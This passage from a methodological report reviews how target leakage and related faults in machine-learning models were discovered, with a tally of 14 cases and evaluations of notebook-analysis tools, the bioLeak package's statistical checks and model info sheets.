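| Kaufman and colleagues | Used proxies for the outcome as features | Target leakage |

These were also the only four of the 12 papers that claimed complex models were better. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of them. In Wang's paper, the difference in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

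The effect of a mistake depends heavily on the data, as the three contamination errors show. In Sharma's benchmark, filling in missing values with the medians of all cases made almost no difference to the score. In the civil-war papers, errors in handling filled-in values accounted for almost all of the complex models' advantage.

According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught any of the four errors by reading the papers alone, so code review was essential. But general doubt about high accuracy prompted the project. Kapoor and Narayanan became interested in the subject during a 2020 seminar that questioned claims of ever more accurate prediction. A reviewer with time for only a few of the 12 papers could have found every error by starting with those that reported a large advantage for complex models.

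Code review is less suited to catching the proxies than the other errors, because a reviewer has to know what a column measures to recognize it as a proxy. Feature attribution might have flagged the proxies, but Kapoor and Narayanan do not describe using it.

### A tally of 14 target leaks

This small tally covers the cases whose discovery someone has described in reasonable detail. It includes the target leaks from the earlier sections, the proxies in the civil-war study and one more case, a model that predicts which engineering students will drop out. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) reports that this model had an F1 and an AUROC of 1.00 on every part of the data, which its developers considered virtually impossible for data on education. They then checked the inputs and found two columns recorded after the outcome, one for whether the student was still enrolled and one for whether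 the student had graduated.

Seven entries in the online list mention illegitimate features, but the tally covers only two of them, the letter about hypertension and the civil-war study. The other five cover up to 223 papers, so the totals could change considerably if someone traced how those leaks were found. The tally also leaves out planted leaks and leaks described only briefly, such as the possible one in the Parkinson's disease data.

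The last five rows of the table list other faults for comparison and are not counted in the totals. The fourth column covers any feature ranking, weight or curve that showed the problem, whether or not anyone noticed it.

| Case | What raised suspicion | What confirmed it | Did an attribution or readable model show it? | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient numbers in the breast cancer contest | Exploring the data | Cancer rates in each range of numbers | Partly; adding the column raised the score | During the contest |
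| Empty diagnosis fields in the pneumonia contest | Exploring the data | The pattern in the test data | Only indirectly, in the models' scores | During the contest |
| Company websites that named the product | Exploring the data | Product names on buyers' sites | Unknown | Apparently before use |
| Bank's count of products | Feature importance | An investigation after the campaign failed | Yes | Suspected before use, confirmed afterwards |
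| Children's chest examination notes | SHAP | Reading the notes | Yes | Before publication |
| Water-quality labels | Unclear | The labelling rule and a decision tree | Yes | After the first release of the data |
| Ovarian cancer biomarkers | Implausible accuracy | Partly, a much lower score with fewer columns | Unknown | Before publication |
| Student dropout | Implausible accuracy | A check of the columns | Unknown | Before publication |
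| Discharge codes in MIMIC | Knowledge of the data | Documentation, and models trained on codes alone | Yes in those models; unknown in the 37 earlier studies | After publication |
| Hypertension in Maine | Published feature ranking | Nothing so far | Yes | After publication and use |
| Kidney disease | Knowledge of how doctors diagnose it | Partly, models with and without the tests | Yes, in several studies | After publication |
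| Heart attacks in a telephone survey | Knowledge of the questions | Nothing; the survey has no dates | Unknown | After publication of earlier studies |
| Epic sepsis alert | External validation | Partly, scores from before clinicians acted | Customers could read the formula | After use in hundreds of hospitals |
| Proxies in a civil-war model | Review of text and code | Running the analysis again | Unknown | After publication |
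| Asthma and pneumonia (treatment effect) | A readable rule | Nothing; no treatment records | Yes | Before use |
| Intensive care thresholds (treatment effects) | Search of EBM curves | Partly, treatment records for two of four curves | Yes | In research models |
| Missing oxygen measurements (recording artefact) | Odd EBM curve | Counting the missing values | Yes | In a research model |
| Heart disease predicted with 99% accuracy (contamination) | Implausible accuracy | Rebuilding the analysis | Unknown | After publication |
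| Three other civil-war papers (contamination) | Review of text and code | Running the analysis again | Unknown | After publication |

Feature importance or attribution raised the first suspicion in three of the 14 target leaks. Data exploration did so in three, knowledge of the data or the outcome in another three, implausible accuracy in two, and external validation and code review in one each. It is unclear what first raised suspicion in the water-quality case.

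Of the three attribution cases, only the one involving chest examination notes is known to have used SHAP. It is also the only one where developers removed the feature before publication or use, although the notes may have been a legitimate input.

None of the 14 leaks was first suspected because of a glass-box model. In all three rows on treatment effects and recording artefacts, however, the suspicion did come from a glass-box model. Those faults had produced patterns that contradicted medical knowledge, and leaks seldom produce such patterns.

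Attribution did not settle whether a feature was a leak in any of the 14 cases. Where someone confirmed a leak, they used other evidence, such as the text of the notes or how the bank had calculated its product counts.

Some of these classifications are debatable. The bank's model also predicted ten times the usual response rate, which could count as implausible accuracy. Readers of the hypertension ranking needed to know what lisinopril is for, so that case could count as knowledge of the data. Moving both cases would leave only one under attribution. Keeping both and adding the breast cancer contest, where the team noticed that the score rose with the patient number, would make four.

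The totals also depend on whether we count cases or affected papers. The discharge codes count as one case but affected 37 published studies, while the chest examination notes affected one. Counting papers would make knowledge of the data by far the most common way leaks were caught, mainly because reviewers who know about one unsuitable column can check many papers for it.

### Leaks missing from the tally

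Developers seldom report the leaks they remove, so the tally probably undercounts those that attribution caught during development. It also undercounts leaks that a chart displayed but nobody recognized at the time. These are counted only if an outsider later notices them, which requires access to the chart or at least to a list of inputs.

Suppose SHAP charts display 100 leaks. Developers notice 60 of them and delete the features, and one developer writes about it. They miss the other 40, and outside readers later find four of those. The published record then contains one success and four failures, even though developers caught most of the leaks. The record could look the same if developers had noticed only ten of the leaks. The published cases therefore can't show, even roughly, how often attribution works.

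Publication also affects how often the other checks appear in the tally. A developer who reads the documentation and leaves out an unsuitable column before training has prevented a leak but will seldom report it, although the team studying smoking dependence did. Implausible accuracy can reveal only strong leaks, so the tally probably misses weak ones that no other check found. Code review requires shared code, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that journals often don't ask for code or data during peer review.

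To get a better count, developers would need to record every feature they remove on suspicion of leakage, what prompted the suspicion and how they resolved it. A hospital or company that builds many models could do this internally. Researchers could also measure missed leaks by checking how many of the 37 MIMIC studies published a ranking that included a discharge code.

### Software that reads code

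Some alternatives to attribution have measured detection rates. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-tested tool for checking code. Notebooks are files that combine code with its results, and many data scientists use them to build models. The tool uses static analysis, which examines code without running it.

The program distinguishes operations that treat each row separately, such as doubling every value in a column, from those that combine rows, such as subtracting the column's average. It then traces the data backwards from the commands that train and test the model. If an operation combined rows that included test cases, and its result reached the training data, the program reports a leak.

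Yang and colleagues give an example of a leak that this method can catch. They generated 10,000 columns of random numbers and a random outcome for each of 200 cases, then chose the 25 columns most closely related to the outcome before splitting the data. The model appeared to be right 76% of the time, although no model could truly predict the outcome better than a coin toss.

To measure the tool's accuracy, one of the researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen notebooks by hand for three kinds of fault: errors in preparing the data, overlap between training and test data, and repeated use of the same test data to choose a model. The tool could process 94 of the notebooks. It found 40 of the 59 faults that the researchers had identified and reported one other fault incorrectly. Six of the 19 misses were due to unsupported software libraries.

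The researchers also report an accuracy of 92.9%, but a tool that never reported a fault would have scored 79%, because 223 of the 282 checks had no fault to find. The detection rate, 40 of 59 faults, is more informative, though it may be slightly too high. A second researcher reviewed a notebook only when the tool and the hand label disagreed, so a fault that both missed would not be among the 59.

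This review also gives a rare measure of how accurately people detect leakage by reading code. The first researcher was looking specifically for leakage, yet their labels needed correction in seven of the 100 notebooks.

The figure of about 30% that Apicella and colleagues cite comes from this tool, which detected at least one fault in 29.6% of 107,603 public notebooks. The rate was 33.0% in notebooks for course assignments and 16.2% in tutorials. The most common fault, found in 18.5% of all notebooks, was repeated use of the test data. Apicella and colleagues class this too as biased evaluation rather than leakage. If this fault were excluded, the share of notebooks with a detected leak would be between 12.3% and 18.8%.

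None of these figures applies to target leakage, which Yang and colleagues explicitly excluded because detecting it requires a deep understanding of what the data mean. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) describes a plugin for the PyCharm code editor that flags leaks and suggests how to fix them. Like Yang and colleagues' work, it deals with keeping training, evaluation and test data separate.

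### Software that tests the data

One of the target leakage checks in the R package *bioLeak* scores each column by how well it alone separates the two outcomes, using 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|. A column scores 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it separates the outcomes perfectly. The default report flags scores of at least 0.9, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.95. The palliative-care code in the example of 1,000 admissions would score 0.60, so it would not be flagged.

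The package's developer, Selçuk Korkmaz, tested this check on simulated data with four kinds of planted leak and no legitimate predictors. It flagged the leaked column in all 50 datasets where that column was a slightly noisy copy of the outcome. It flagged nothing in the datasets with the other three kinds of leak: each patient's average outcome, each laboratory batch's average outcome, and a measurement from the future.

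A second check combines the columns and tests whether they jointly predict the outcome better than chance. It gave a warning in 74% of the datasets with planted leaks and 6% of those without. The 74% understates how well the check detects informative leaks, because one of the four planted leaks, the future measurement, contained no information about the outcome in these simulations. If the check caught nearly all of the other three and raised only occasional false alarms for the future measurement, its warning rate would be close to 74%.

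The weakness of this check appears when the data also contain legitimate predictors. It then gave a warning in every condition, including datasets without leaks, because it can't tell whether a successful prediction comes from a leak or from a real risk factor. The package's permutation test has the same problem. It shuffles the outcomes among the cases and checks whether the model's predictions fit the real outcomes better than the shuffled ones. The table shows how often it gave a warning:

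| Planted leak | No real predictors, 100 cases | No real predictors, 500 cases | Real predictors, 100 cases | Real predictors, 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% | 57% | 98% |
| Average outcome for each patient | 85% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Average outcome for each batch | 89% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Noisy copy of the outcome | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Measurement from the future | 9% | 9% | 65% | 100% |

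With 500 cases and real predictors, a warning is almost no evidence of leakage, because the test also gives one for 98% of the clean datasets. Clinical data nearly always contain some real predictors, so the rates for data without them are a poor guide to how the test would perform in a hospital.

Korkmaz also tried the checks on gene measurements from 2,015 ovarian cancer samples, used to predict three-year survival. He added three leaked columns, including a very noisy copy of the outcome, which together raised the AUROC from 0.717 to 0.810. The noisy copy scored 0.54 on the single-column check, well below the threshold, so the software did not flag it. The combined check gave a warning for the data with leaks but not for the original data. This result is more encouraging than the simulations, but it comes from only one dataset, and the check does not identify which column to remove.

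These results suggest that Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues went too far in ruling out statistical detection of leakage, if they meant that software can never find a suspicious column. But they were right on the point that matters most for hospital data, because no such test can show whether a strong predictor was available when the prediction had to be made.

These detection rates can't be compared with those for attribution, because each team planted different leaks in different data. The SAP team's comparison of attribution with simpler checks did not include code analysis or human reviewers. A fair comparison would test all of these methods on the same models, with some leaks that copy the outcome and others that come from ordinary columns recorded too late.

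### Written justifications and small trials

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers complete a 21-question form, called a model info sheet, and publish it with their model. In it, researchers justify how they separated training and test data, how they chose test cases, and why every feature is legitimate. They may justify similar features as a group, which makes the form practical for a model with hundreds of inputs.

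The form addresses target leakage more directly than the software does, because someone has to explain why each input is suitable. A team using discharge codes to predict death would have to state that the codes were available when the prediction was made, and a reviewer could check that claim against the documentation. But a researcher who misunderstands a column may give a confident but wrong answer, and reviewers can't fully verify the form without the code and data.

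Kapoor and Narayanan report that filling in the form would have revealed the errors in all four civil-war papers. They already knew about the errors, so their assessment does not show how often other researchers would find a leak this way. A proper test would give the form to people who had not seen the corrected results.

Developers can also try a model on a small scale before relying on it, a common recommendation for commercial systems. The bank could have sent its insurance offer to a few thousand customers and compared their response with the predicted rate. This would have exposed the leak without anyone having to identify the faulty column. A small trial of the Epic alert would have been harder to interpret, because the hospital would have had to count only the alerts that came before clinicians began to respond.
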